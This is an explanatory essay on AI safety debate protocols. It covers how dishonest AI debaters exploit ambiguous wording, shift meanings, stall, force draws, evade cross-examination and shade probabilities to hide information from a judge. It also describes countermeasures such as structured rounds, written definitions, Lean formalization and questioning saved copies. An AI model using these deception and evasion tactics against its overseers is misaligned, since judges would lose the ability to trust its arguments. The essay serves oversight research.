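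A motte-and-bailey castle has only one safe place, but the iceberg debater has two. The debater can safely talk about the ice alone when the opponent disputes the increase, and about the ice and air together when the opponent disputes the overflow. The debater also only has to hold out until the final round, whereas the castle's defenders must wait for the attackers to leave. Shackel calls the diagnosis of a motte and bailey "invariably fatal", since people who know the doctrine can see the wavering once somebody points it out. But the judge in a safety debate doesn't know the subject, and pointing out the shift often wasn't enough.

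### Why a judge can't simply penalise unclear wording

Barnes and colleagues reject a rule that anyone who makes an ambiguous claim loses, because the honest debater will inevitably make ambiguous claims too. For example, the key to the iceberg problem is that a floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, but "iceberg" and "weight" are both on the list of words with several readings. A dishonest opponent could correctly point out that air slightly supports the part of the iceberg above the water. With the invented numbers above, that makes a difference of about a third of a gram in 900. This doesn't affect whether the tub overflows, but a judge would need to know some physics to be sure.

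Honest debaters can't avoid the penalty by being careful, either. Van Laar argues that speakers can't know in advance every way a listener will interpret their words, or which premises the listener will accept. In an example from a Dutch court case, W.B., who had drunk some beer and whose driving licence was suspended, wanted to move his car to a nearby car park. He walked alongside and pushed it with the engine running, and was arrested. Van Laar imagines the defence arguing that W.B. didn't drive, and that the court can convict only if he did. He didn't drive in a narrow sense of the word, but the law uses a wider sense that covers what he did.

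This has the same structure as the iceberg argument, but the defence lawyer isn't necessarily cheating. The lawyer may have noticed both senses and sincerely expected the judge to accept the narrow one. Van Laar concludes that banning ambiguous sentences from a discussion would be unreasonable, and that the other side should instead have a way to object to them.

Objections also need limits, or a debater could stall by questioning every word. Van Laar's *Ambiguity in argument* (2010) adds ways to test whether an objection was appropriate, to discourage nitpicking. In the 2001 version, a critic who alleges ambiguity must spell out the different readings. A critic who alleges equivocation must also win the argument whichever reading the speaker picks, or withdraw the charge.

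These rules are sensible, but a weak judge would find them hard to apply. Van Laar imagines a machine that the two speakers can consult to find out whether the language allows each reading. Safety debate has no such machine, so the judge would have to decide. In van Laar's discussions, the critic is also the person the speaker is trying to persuade, so a critic who sees through an argument can refuse to accept it, whereas an honest debater in safety debate still has to convince the judge.

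### Telling a shift from an honest clarification

Honest debaters also often clarify what they meant just when it helps them, because many ambiguities go unnoticed until somebody attacks the claim. So the timing and convenience of a clarification are not good evidence of cheating.

Replacing a term with its stated meaning throughout an argument is more informative than the definition alone. Shackel does this with a passage by Michel Foucault, who had defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces "truth" with that definition, the exciting claims turn into ordinary remarks about institutions. Foucault had written his definition down, so doing that doesn't by itself prevent a shift in meaning. The same substitution turns the iceberg argument into "the volume of ice below the waterline increases, so the water spills over", which makes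 the missing step much easier to see.

Van Laar requires a speaker who accepts that a sentence is ambiguous to restate the complete argument with that sentence replaced everywhere, and not to use the original wording again while the objection stands. This makes an honest debater's argument somewhat longer, but a debater who has been relying on both readings has to give up one of the premises.

Substitution can also show that an honest debater's argument is correct even though it uses one term in two senses. A commenter on the 2020 writeup described a correct argument in which *x* is 2 in one place and 4 in another because someone squared it. The argument still works if the two values get different names.

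However, an argument can fail this test through an innocent mistake, as the defence of W.B. does. If the debater would have given the same reading had the opponent attacked the other premise, they had a definite claim in mind, even if it was wrong; otherwise, they were changing the meaning to suit the attack. An ordinary transcript can't show which happened if it records an attack on only one premise. Notes the debater wrote before the attack would help, as would the answer of a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which premise was attacked.

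## Do fixed formats and written definitions make claims precise enough?

In free-text debates, debaters didn't have to answer questions or define their terms. Barnes and colleagues first tried to fix this with a stricter format, in which debaters stated separate claims, objected to specific ones and followed a single dispute to the end. This made debaters answer, but their answers could still be ambiguous.

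### The rules of 2020

In each round, one debater defends a disputed claim and the other defends an objection to it. In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. The judge decides whether the claim with the objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

Both debaters begin by writing their arguments at the same time. Each argument has two to four supporting claims, which together with the main claim can total no more than 250 characters. In free text, a dishonest debater who set out the problem first could leave the honest one able only to attack. Here both have to build a case, so neither frames the question alone. The limit also leaves little room to repeat a persuasive point in slightly different words.

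Next, both debaters list their objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and in at most 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the whole argument fits together. In the example, the dishonest debater says that five of the nine primes are no greater than 10, and the honest debater objects that only four are. Judges of free-text debates lost track of which criticisms the debaters had answered. Listing each objection with its target makes the answers easier to track and makes it harder to pretend that a criticism was about something else.

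The debater under attack must then cede or challenge each objection. A ceded objection becomes part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues describe challenging one as being "happy to die on the hill" of whether it was correct. This rule stops debaters from ignoring objections.

One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. A debater therefore can't escape by changing the subject or answering a question with a new one. The rounds continue until they reach a fixed limit or nobody challenges anything, and then the judge decides the last round. In the example, the last round is about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10. Free-text debates rarely narrowed to such a small question.

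The judge also assumes that one debater is completely honest. A debater should therefore lose if there is good evidence that they lied, and the judge can accept any claim that both debaters agree on.

Some of these rules had side effects. If a debate ends because nobody challenged anything, the judge is instructed to assume that the ceded objections would probably have held up. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. If an honest debater would win 90% of the time after ceding a bad objection, but only 85% of the time if the whole debate came to depend on it, the debater does better by ceding. An opponent with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better chance than that.

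Debaters could also still stall. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a random draw decides who chooses the next dispute, a dishonest debater can choose the same question every time they win the draw, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can check. To prevent this, they deducted a small part of a debater's score for each extra round that debater requested, and ended the debate when neither side would accept the deduction.

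People needed practice to debate under these rules. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, the team's August 2020 call for testers, describes the rules as "somewhat complicated". It asks people who want to become trained honest debaters to commit, ideally, at least five hours a week for two months or more.

### What the stricter formats exposed

Barnes and colleagues considered several rigid formats, including formal styles of argument and rules that made debaters commit to claims in advance. All of them exposed problems with ambiguity. Debaters who had to stand by a specific claim could often interpret it in whatever way suited the current dispute.

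Much of this ambiguity was probably already present in free-text debates. Judges would have had fewer chances to notice it there, because a debater who can ignore a question has no need to reinterpret their own words. But the new format must also have added some, since it gives debaters 250 characters to refer to concepts that the judge may never have encountered, and each new round omits most of the surrounding argument. The team doesn't separate the two effects, which would require running debates under the same rules with looser limits.

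Attempts to put ordinary arguments into a fixed form have also disappointed. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) mentions a dozen failed projects for improving debate, and argues that real disputes almost never correspond to a map of premises and conclusions. Those projects were meant for online arguments, where people can decline to use such a map. Training could make AI debaters fill one in, whether or not it suited the dispute.

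Competitive debaters show how people adapt to strict rules when winning matters. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former school debater, recommends borrowing from American policy debate, which has fixed speech times and bans new arguments in the final speeches. Debaters have responded to the time limits by reading their arguments aloud at about 300 words a minute. In a comment on the post, a former debater who now researches safety debate says that people in the most competitive formats often don't argue about the announced topic.

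### Comparing answers instead of ruling on claims

By December 2020, the team had changed the debates so that each debater broke the main question into subquestions and answered them. The opponent could propose a different answer to any subquestion, and the judge had to decide which answer was better rather than whether a claim was true.

Barnes and Christiano explain the change with the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king. Bertrand Russell held that such a sentence is false, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. A judge who had to rule on the sentence would first have to settle that dispute. But if the question is whether the King of France is bald, and one debater says "no" while the other says that France has no king, the second answer is better on either theory.

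The change also helps with vague words. If someone asks whether the café by the station is open late, "until half past eight" is a better answer than "yes", and nobody has to decide what counts as late. Similarly, a debater asked whether study 14 has a clear flaw can describe the flaw and say how much it could change the result.

When a word is ambiguous, the honest debater can cover both readings in one answer. If the question is whether the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, the dishonest debater might say "yes", while the honest debater says that the ice displaces more but the total stays the same. A judge who understands the difference should prefer the honest debater's answer, whatever the dishonest debater later claims to have meant. If the debate were instead about whether the "yes" is true, the dishonest debater could win by talking only about the ice.

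However, the honest debater has to notice the ambiguity before answering, and the judge has to see why the distinction matters. Dishonest debaters can also draw distinctions, including pointless ones that make an answer look careful. The word "better" is also ambiguous, since the more accurate answer may not be the more helpful one.

Debaters can replace another vague word, "probably", with a number, but simply checking whose number was closer to the outcome rewards overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98% and the opponent says 99.99%, the opponent's answer will look better 98 times in 100. They therefore scored debaters with a rule that gives the best average score to whoever states the right probability. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the actual outcome. Under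 this rule, the exaggerated answer scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one in each of the 98 cases and about 5.3 points less in each of the other two. Over the hundred cases, it gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

### When true answers mislead together

A debater can answer every subquestion correctly and still lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest side could say that the iceberg floats lower once the air has gone, and that more of the ice is then under water. Both answers are right, so the honest debater has no false answer to correct. The mistake is in inferring from them that the tub overflows.

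To solve this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer to the main question is better in light of the answers just given. The debaters can dispute this question like any other, so the honest debater can make it the subject of the next round and argue there that more ice under water doesn't have to raise the water level. The earlier rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, but the new question gave them a fixed place in every round.

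In the two-premise argument from X to Y, the subquestions cover X, and the added question covers whether X implies Y. This is enough when X has one clear meaning, as "more of the ice is under water" does. If X is ambiguous, as "the iceberg's displacement increases" is, the debate still follows only one of the two disputes, and the opponent can pick the reading that suits it. Barnes and Christiano list misleading implications and ambiguity as separate problems, and use cross-examination to address ambiguity.

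### Defining the terms first

Debaters could also define their terms before they start arguing. For the iceberg debate, a definition might look like this:

> Displacement is the volume below the waterline taken up by the ice and the air sealed inside it, not counting any water that has entered the cavity.

This definition rules out the trick of counting the water in the cavity as part of the iceberg, but it is 146 characters long. The dishonest debater's whole argument about the overflow, as Barnes and colleagues report it, is 133. Together they exceed the limit by about 30 characters, with only one term defined.

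The definition also uses words that a debater could dispute. The argument is about escaping air, and it isn't clear whether air still counts as "sealed inside" once it has begun to leak. "The waterline" could mean the water level in the tub or the level inside the cavity. More definitions could settle these questions but would raise others. Experts can stop defining terms when the remaining questions don't affect the argument, but the judge doesn't know the subject well enough to tell when that is.

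The 2020 rules let debaters save space by numbering a piece of text and then referring to it by number, so that a claim can read "(3) implies (4)". Each number always stands for the same words, but those words can still have two readings, and a judge who doesn't remember them has to reread them.

Longer explanations may not be enough either. Barnes and Christiano thought some ambiguity might remain even if they wrote a long explanation of the question in a physics puzzle, so they had a neutral person answer questions about the puzzle's wording.

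### Writing out the whole argument in advance

A commenter on the December update proposed a way to get more detail without making the judge read all of it. Each debater would first write a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, and read the other's. During the debate, they could quote short passages. The honest debater could quote two passages that contradict each other. They could also quote one and say that nothing supports it, and the opponent would then have to produce the supporting sentences.

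Writing out the full argument before anyone attacks it should make it harder to change what a claim means. A full argument about the overflowing tub would have to include an explanation of why the water level rises. If that explanation depended on the total displacement, the honest debater could quote it when the opponent later talked about the ice alone.

Barnes replied that the method works only for questions where the argument is short enough for the debaters to write down in full. If every claim rests on three others and the argument goes ten levels deep, it contains 88,573 claims, which is too many to write down. A debate that follows one path through the argument has to state only 31 of them.

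Barnes also described the limit in terms of complexity theory. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debates with the arguments written in advance can settle problems in the class MA, where one side writes a proof of manageable length and a checker who can make random choices verifies it. The team had originally hoped for PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger.

Even so, Barnes called the suggestion a good one and said it was close to how the team expected to run debates in practice. It looks feasible for the physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano show parts of two honest arguments. Each part has around 30 claims and covers less than half of the argument, so a full version might have somewhat more than 60 claims, which would fit on a few pages.

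In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, the debate researcher repeats Barnes's point to explain why policy debate is a poor model for the theory. Policy debaters must present their whole case in the opening speeches, while safety debate is supposed to work for arguments too large to present. For free-text debates, the researcher still suggests that each side should set out its full position at the start, and that later arguments should count only if they respond to something new. Applied to definitions, this rule would stop a debater from introducing a convenient meaning late in the debate, but it would also prevent an honest debater from clarifying a word whose ambiguity nobody had noticed.

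### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Automated fact-checking has a similar problem, and researchers in that field have measured how often it occurs. A fact-checking system splits a long text into short claims and looks for evidence on each. Splitting the text separates claims from their context, as recursion does in a debate, so many systems rewrite each claim to make sense by itself, a step called decontextualization.

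*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a five-step version in which a language model carries out every step. The model splits sentences into single statements and replaces pronouns and incomplete names. It then restores missing links of time, cause and comparison, adds unstated background assumptions, and revises any claim that is not concrete enough to check.

Rewriting a claim can still leave out something important. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim seems complete, but it comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A system that finds Smith opposing AI regulation may call the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. By contrast, a claim about how "the court" halted the Florida recount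 is clear without naming the court, because only one court could be meant.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. They rewrite each claim to include as much context as possible, search for evidence on the original and the rewritten version separately, and compare the results. They tested their own system, Claimify, and three others this way, using answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant as source texts. They used an older language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite and check the claims. The table gives ranges because they used two search engines.

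| System | Claims that follow from the source | Claims whose verdict changes with full context |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 11.5–12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 11.9–12.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 12.5–13.0% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 13.0–13.5% |

So a claim can follow from its source and still get a different verdict when it stands alone, though some verdicts may have changed because each version of a claim had its own search for evidence. For another 7–8% of Claimify's claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as an architect", shortened from a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A fact-checker might find a man named Miller who designs buildings and confirm the short claim for the wrong reason. Altogether, about 19% of Claimify's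 claims lacked context that mattered.

Claimify also checks for ambiguity in the source. In one example, a sentence credits AI with progress in clean energy and greener farming at two companies, A and B, without making clear whether both companies worked in both fields. If the surrounding text says that A builds solar panels and B reduces water use on farms, most readers will agree on who did what. If it says only that both are environmental pioneers, readers may disagree, and Claimify discards the sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson's counts imply that Claimify discarded only about 1% of usable sentences for this reason. The counts don't measure how many ambiguous sentences it missed.

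A fact-checker can reasonably discard an unclear sentence and move on to the next one. In a debate, discarding unclear sentences would penalize honest debaters as well as dishonest ones for being ambiguous.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the tests aren't directly comparable. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three methods using Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. About 1–9% of claims didn't make sense by themselves, and 0.4–9% didn't follow from the source, depending on the method, the texts and the model that judged the results.

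The study also found that adding context can introduce information that the source doesn't support. VeriScore produced the fewest incomplete claims, but on the harder set of texts, 3–4% of its claims went beyond the source, compared with 1.5–2% for TriQua, the researchers' own method. TriQua keeps a short core claim and attaches conditions to it separately. For example, it attaches the year to a claim about the population of France, so a checker can reject the year without rejecting the rest. A debater could use the same format to object to a single condition.

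When the evidence was supplied, checking short claims whole worked better than splitting them. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines two kinds of error, the largest model scored 86.2 when it checked whole claims and 85.9 when it split them with TriQua. A smaller model scored 87.6 with whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua. Checking claims whole may not help in a debate, where the full argument is usually too long for the judge to check.

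These error rates probably understate the difficulty for debate. Liu and colleagues don't count it as a mistake when a claim keeps an ambiguity from its source, and in a debate the source is a debater's statement, which may be ambiguous on purpose. Rare errors also matter more in a debate. If just 1% of claims were incomplete, an argument with 60 claims would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one, assuming independent errors. One incomplete claim would give a fact-checker one wrong verdict out of 60, but a dishonest debater could try to steer the whole debate towards it.

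### Translating claims into a proof language

Debaters could avoid ordinary language by writing their claims in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Barnes and colleagues were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and they chose physics puzzles to study less exact reasoning.

Lean does prevent the trick with the primes. A debater can't write "between 5 and 10" and leave it unclear whether the endpoints are included. They have to choose an expression such as `Finset.Icc 5 10`, which includes both, or `Finset.Ioc 5 10`, which leaves out the 5. Whichever they choose, Lean will reject either one of the counts or the step from the counts to the total.

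But the formal statement may not mean what the original sentence meant. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, not the English sentence. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who writes displacement as a natural number of cubic centimetres can therefore prove that the displacement after a leak minus the displacement before it is never negative. This sounds as if the displacement can never fall. The proof is correct, but it would also hold for an iceberg that had lost half its weight, and so half its displacement, because Lean would compute the difference as 0.

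Another danger is that a translator may accidentally include two assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of whatever the debater wants to show.

To find such mistakes, someone has to understand both the original claim and the formal version. In a debate, the judge would have to do this, with help from debaters who disagree about the translation. It may still be much less work than following the proof, since a long proof can have a short statement. In mathematics, where most terms already have exact definitions, checking the statement instead of the proof is worthwhile. But before anyone could prove in Lean that study 14 has a clear methodological flaw, they would have to define "clear methodological flaw", and the debaters could argue about that definition just as they did about the phrase.

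## How does cross-examination hold a debater to one meaning?

Nobody can define in advance every word that an opponent might later dispute. Barnes ran into a form of this problem while looking for a way to make debaters commit to all their claims before a debate. Barnes told Filan that debaters couldn't write down everything they might need, especially with an opponent looking for a question they hadn't covered. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking the question of a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

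The operators of an AI system can save a copy of it at any moment, which nobody can do with a person. In cross-examination, a technique Barnes and colleagues added to their structured debates, a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. If the opponent left a word undefined, the debater can ask the copy from that point what it meant by the word.

### Questioning a saved copy

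The rules work like this:

1. When a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks one of these texts and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy, which has seen nothing that happened after its own statement, answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, to separate copies that can't communicate with each other.
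5. The opponent chooses an answer to show to the judge. The question and answer take the place of an argument from the opponent, with a label showing who answered.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater shows the judge the result. An exchange can be up to 400 characters long, compared with 250 for an ordinary argument.

Under these rules, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. This works even if the author hadn't thought about the question, because the copy being questioned has to answer without knowing which answer will help. Debaters can also use early questions to find claims that both sides accept, which the judge can then treat as true.

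Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that operators can run several copies of a language model, or question the same model after removing earlier debate messages from its context. The model still needs a statement and everything before it in its context to answer a question about what the statement meant, so the operators should remove only the messages that came after it.

### Why the copy must not know what came next

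A debater who shifts meanings needs to know which premise is under attack. In the iceberg debate, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and each meaning protected a different premise. If the honest debater asks which one was meant in the final round, the opponent can pick the meaning that protects the premise under attack. In cross-examination, the honest debater instead asks a copy of the opponent saved when it wrote the claim. The copy can't tell which premise will be attacked, so it has to guess or settle on a meaning that leaves one premise false.

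The question also mustn't reveal what is in dispute. If the question mentions that the water might not overflow, the copy can work out that it should include the air. In their sample question for this debate, Barnes and colleagues just ask whether the displacement is that of the ice and air or only of the ice.

Human debaters in American policy debate face three minutes of cross-examination after each opening speech. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends cross-examination to expose errors, deception and bad citations. The speaker has to answer before hearing the rebuttals, which makes it harder to tailor a definition to them. But the questioner has to think of every question before the rebuttals, when it may not be clear which words will matter. With saved copies of an AI opponent, a debater can wait until a word becomes important and then question a copy from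 before that point.

What a debater doesn't know also matters in the formal theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as questioning independent copies of the debaters that can't communicate, and use it to generate random numbers that neither debater controls. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If either number is random, so is the result, provided the other debater didn't know that number when choosing. A debater who had already seen 0.3 and wanted a result of 0.7 could answer 0.4.

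However, these proofs don't show that cross-examination can settle what a claim means, because every claim in them has a fixed meaning. In their simplest protocol, where the judge checks a single disputed step, nobody questions a copy. The argument that cross-examination helps with ambiguity comes from Barnes and colleagues. They also report that it extends debate in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that researchers believe is larger.

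### The primes debate

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the technique with their debate about counting primes. In the second round, the dishonest debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", for a total of five primes up to 10, which is one too many.

Before objecting, the honest debater asks the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. This stops the opponent from replacing "between" with another unclear phrase, such as "from 5 to 10".

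In the team's example, the dishonest debater answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The two ranges now meet without overlapping, so the addition is valid. But the only prime from 6 to 10 is 7, so the claim that there are two is false. The honest debater objects to that claim, and the judge needs to check only five numbers.

If the dishonest debater had instead said that the range includes 5, both counts would be right, but 5 would be counted twice. The honest debater would then accept the counts and object to adding them.

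The dishonest debater could also refuse to answer, perhaps by saying that everyone knows what "between" means. The honest debater can then ask something simpler, such as "Is 5 one of your two primes?" If the dishonest debater still refuses, the honest debater can show the refusal to the judge. Even a judge who knows little about primes can see that someone who has counted two of them should be able to name them.

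The timing of the question matters because the honest debater asked it before choosing which premise to dispute, and could therefore choose the one that the answer made false. Suppose they had noticed the ambiguity only in the final round, when the debate was already about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10. If the saved copy then says that the range includes 5, the opponent is committed to a meaning that makes the disputed claim true. The mistake is then in the addition, which the debaters are no longer debating.

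An honest debater who hasn't asked in advance therefore has to predict the answer. Barnes and colleagues assume the debater can do this, because both debaters are copies of the same model and know everything the other knows. A commenter on their writeup questioned this, arguing that two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own, even if they could see the other's, and that debaters might do the same with their arguments. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the internal values that a neural network computes as it runs, so that a single model would in effect produce both sides of the debate. The reply also expressed a fair amount of uncertainty about such details.

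### Asking the same question ten times

A copy of the debater that doesn't know which meaning will help could choose one at random. Asking another copy the same question may then produce a contradiction. If there are two possible readings and each copy independently gives the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise, the probability that *n* answers include both is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

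| Probability of the more common reading | Chance of a contradiction in ten answers | Questions needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 90% | 65% | 29 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 299 |

A debater that chooses evenly between the readings will almost certainly contradict itself. One that gives the same reading 99% of the time will usually get through ten questions without a contradiction, but it has in effect committed itself to that reading. The honest debater then knows which reading to expect and can attack the premise that is false under it.

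If the dishonest debater picks one meaning with 90% probability each time, they avoid contradicting themselves across ten answers about a third of the time, nearly always by giving the more common meaning all ten times. The honest debater then again knows which meaning to attack. Choosing at random therefore doesn't let the dishonest debater keep both meanings, as long as the honest debater asks early enough.

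The honest debater may need to show the judge only one of the ten answers. If the opponent now says the range includes 5, one earlier answer that excludes 5 is enough to expose the change.

But letting debaters choose which answer to show can hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copies misstate its meaning once in a hundred answers, a dishonest opponent who asks ten times has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one misstatement to show. If the copies misstate it once in twenty answers, the chance rises to 40%.

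A judge who saw all ten answers could tell an occasional slip from real disagreement, but the answers could take up to 2,000 characters. A report that nine of the ten excluded 5 would be much shorter. For more complex questions, though, someone would have to decide which answers agreed.

### What a contradiction tells the judge

The judge assumes that one side is completely honest, so the judge should count a contradiction against the debater who made it. The contradiction should count for less if honest debaters often contradict themselves.

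Suppose the judge initially considers both debaters equally likely to be the dishonest one, then learns that one debater's ten answers included both readings. If dishonest debaters choose evenly between the readings and honest ones slip once in a hundred answers, this debater has a 91% chance of being the dishonest one. If honest debaters slip once in twenty answers, the chance falls to 71%. If dishonest debaters are as consistent as honest ones, a contradiction doesn't help the judge identify the dishonest debater.

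All three figures depend on assuming that one side is honest. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that a judge shouldn't favour one side just because it caught the other in a lie. If both debaters are performing badly, the lie is little evidence of who is right. Suppose one debater says there are five primes up to 10 and the other says there are three. Cross-examination might show that the argument for five uses "between" in two senses. A judge who believes that one side must be honest would then choose three, although the answer is four.

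Barnes and colleagues accept that the assumption may be false. They think honesty is still the best strategy as long as it usually beats every dishonest strategy, no matter who wins when both debaters are dishonest.

This argument is about where training should end up, but debaters also have to reach that point. Early in training, both sides may be wrong most of the time. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that if judges reward only complete honesty, debaters may get no credit for becoming somewhat less dishonest, which would make honest strategies hard to learn. A commenter suggested that punishing lies might help, because a debater who lies more often will tend to get caught sooner. But whether this works depends on how judges treat irrelevant errors, since a debater who gets caught will argue that the point didn't matter.

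Demski also considered a rule under which the first debater caught saying something false loses. This could reward debaters for saying as little as possible. A debater who states a total without counting the primes in each range gives the opponent no use of the word "between" to question. Christiano replied that, under the norms he had proposed, a debater who gives reasons would beat one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the other side's. So the judge has to penalise silence as well as contradictions, or debaters will learn from cross-examination not to explain themselves.

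Some inconsistencies are too small to show up in any single answer. Holland and colleagues study a debater who has to state a probability at each step and shades them all slightly in the same direction to convey hidden information. In the least error-prone case they consider, a debater can shade every probability by up to 1/2,400 with almost no effect on its chance of winning. They let the opponent challenge the average error over many recent rounds, which exposes deliberate shading because honest errors tend to cancel out. With a window of 10,000 rounds, a debater who shades by 1/15,000 wins at most one debate in 150, even when its main claim is true, while one who doesn't shade wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more work to check the longer window. The check applies to probabilities, but nobody has an equally simple way to average small shifts in a word's meaning.

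### Cross-examining people

The OpenAI team tested its rules on people, so it used backtracking as one substitute for saved copies. If a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the players return to the round where the statement appeared. The debater confirms the answer, and the opponent can make different choices from there.

In the primes debate, the honest debater might dispute the second count because they expect the range to exclude 5, then learn that the opponent includes it. Backtracking lets the honest debater return and dispute the addition instead. Once the players finish a debate without needing to backtrack, each must have predicted all the answers they wanted to use, much as if both had committed to them in advance.

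This depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer. They wanted to give debaters a reason to do this that didn't depend on good faith.

The alternative was to use teams of two. In the version Barnes and colleagues first described, A and B debate while their partners wait outside. A and B can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If A suspects that B has changed an answer to suit the dispute, A can challenge it. B's partner then reads the debate and notes up to the original statement and answers the same question. A's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from B's partner. If A's partner is right, A's team wins.

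Suppose there are two readings, and B always gives the convenient one while B's partner picks at random. Their answers will differ half the time, and A's partner can then identify B's answer because it is the convenient one. When the answers match, A's partner has to guess, so A's team wins 75% of these challenges overall. If B and B's partner always agree, A's team still wins 50% by guessing. As a commenter pointed out, a dishonest team that expects to lose should therefore make a challenge even when it has nothing to expose.

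A challenge also lets information pass between partners. A dishonest debater stuck with two conflicting answers could make a challenge just so their partner can read the debate and work out which answer to give. Allowing only one challenge per debate wouldn't solve this, since the dishonest team could use it early to stop the honest team from making one later.

Another proposal in the comments leaves out A's partner. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B's partner answer separately, and A wins if their answers differ. A's partner therefore learns nothing, and a team whose answers always match can't lose this way. But B and B's partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the organiser could ask one whether the range includes 5 and the other whether it excludes 5, so that two yeses would contradict each other.

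Yes-or-no questions can also miss a shift in meaning. In a word-guessing game, a player can keep changing the secret word as long as the new one fits all the previous answers. Asking the player and a partner to name the word would expose this, unless the player's notes already specify one. With open questions, someone must then decide whether answers such as "dog" and "canine" count as different.

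In the version Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, the partner answers the questions in the debater's place, having seen the debate only up to the original statement. This version has no guess to win, so a losing team can't gamble on one. Debaters also have a reason to write clear notes, because their partners must rely on them.

The partner, or a saved copy of the AI, might still try to predict how the debate continued and give the answer B would now want. This is harder if the honest debater asks before choosing a premise, because there is no choice yet to predict.

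### How a debater might still escape

An opponent can defeat honest players by asking something too obscure for them to answer consistently. A commenter's example was the old puzzle about whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound, which two honest partners could answer differently without either having changed what they meant. If any difference between partners' answers ends the debate, a dishonest team will look for such questions. Under the ordinary cross-examination rules, the judge sees the exchange and can decide that the difference doesn't matter, but a judge who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell whether it does.

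A dishonest debater can also avoid both contradiction and commitment. When asked whether a claim is true, a saved copy of the debater might reply that the claim is badly framed and neither true nor false, which is sometimes the honest answer. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to meet the objection. If the copy still won't commit, the honest debater can show that answer whenever the opponent tries to rely on the claim. The opponent can then no longer use the claim but doesn't automatically lose the debate, which seems fair because an honest debater may also have a good reason not to answer.

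Cross-examination works as long as the opponent needs specific claims to make a case. Barnes and colleagues think it usually will, but they say some dishonest strategy may defeat it, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency. Clear answers also don't guarantee a sound argument. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater may answer every question about meaning consistently, and the honest debater still won't know where the flaw is.

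A dishonest debater may also try to prevent a verdict. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because debate is useless if it usually ends in a draw. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination might create new ways to force a draw.

The team's later rule, which penalizes a debater for choosing the next dispute, offers some protection against stalling. An honest debater more than recovers the penalty by following a real mistake to the end. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing pointless disputes is penalized each time and never reaches a mistake in the honest argument. But a debater can also stall by giving vague answers, which the rule doesn't penalize.

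It is also unclear whether training would settle on a stable strategy. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give consistent answers that the opponent can't predict. These requirements conflict because the opponent is another copy of the same model.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't secretly agree on a move. If a team always plays rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If teammates choose independently at random, they match only a third of the time, so they would do better to settle on one move, which the other team can again predict. Barnes and colleagues think a game like this has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the teams use, at least one team would want to switch.

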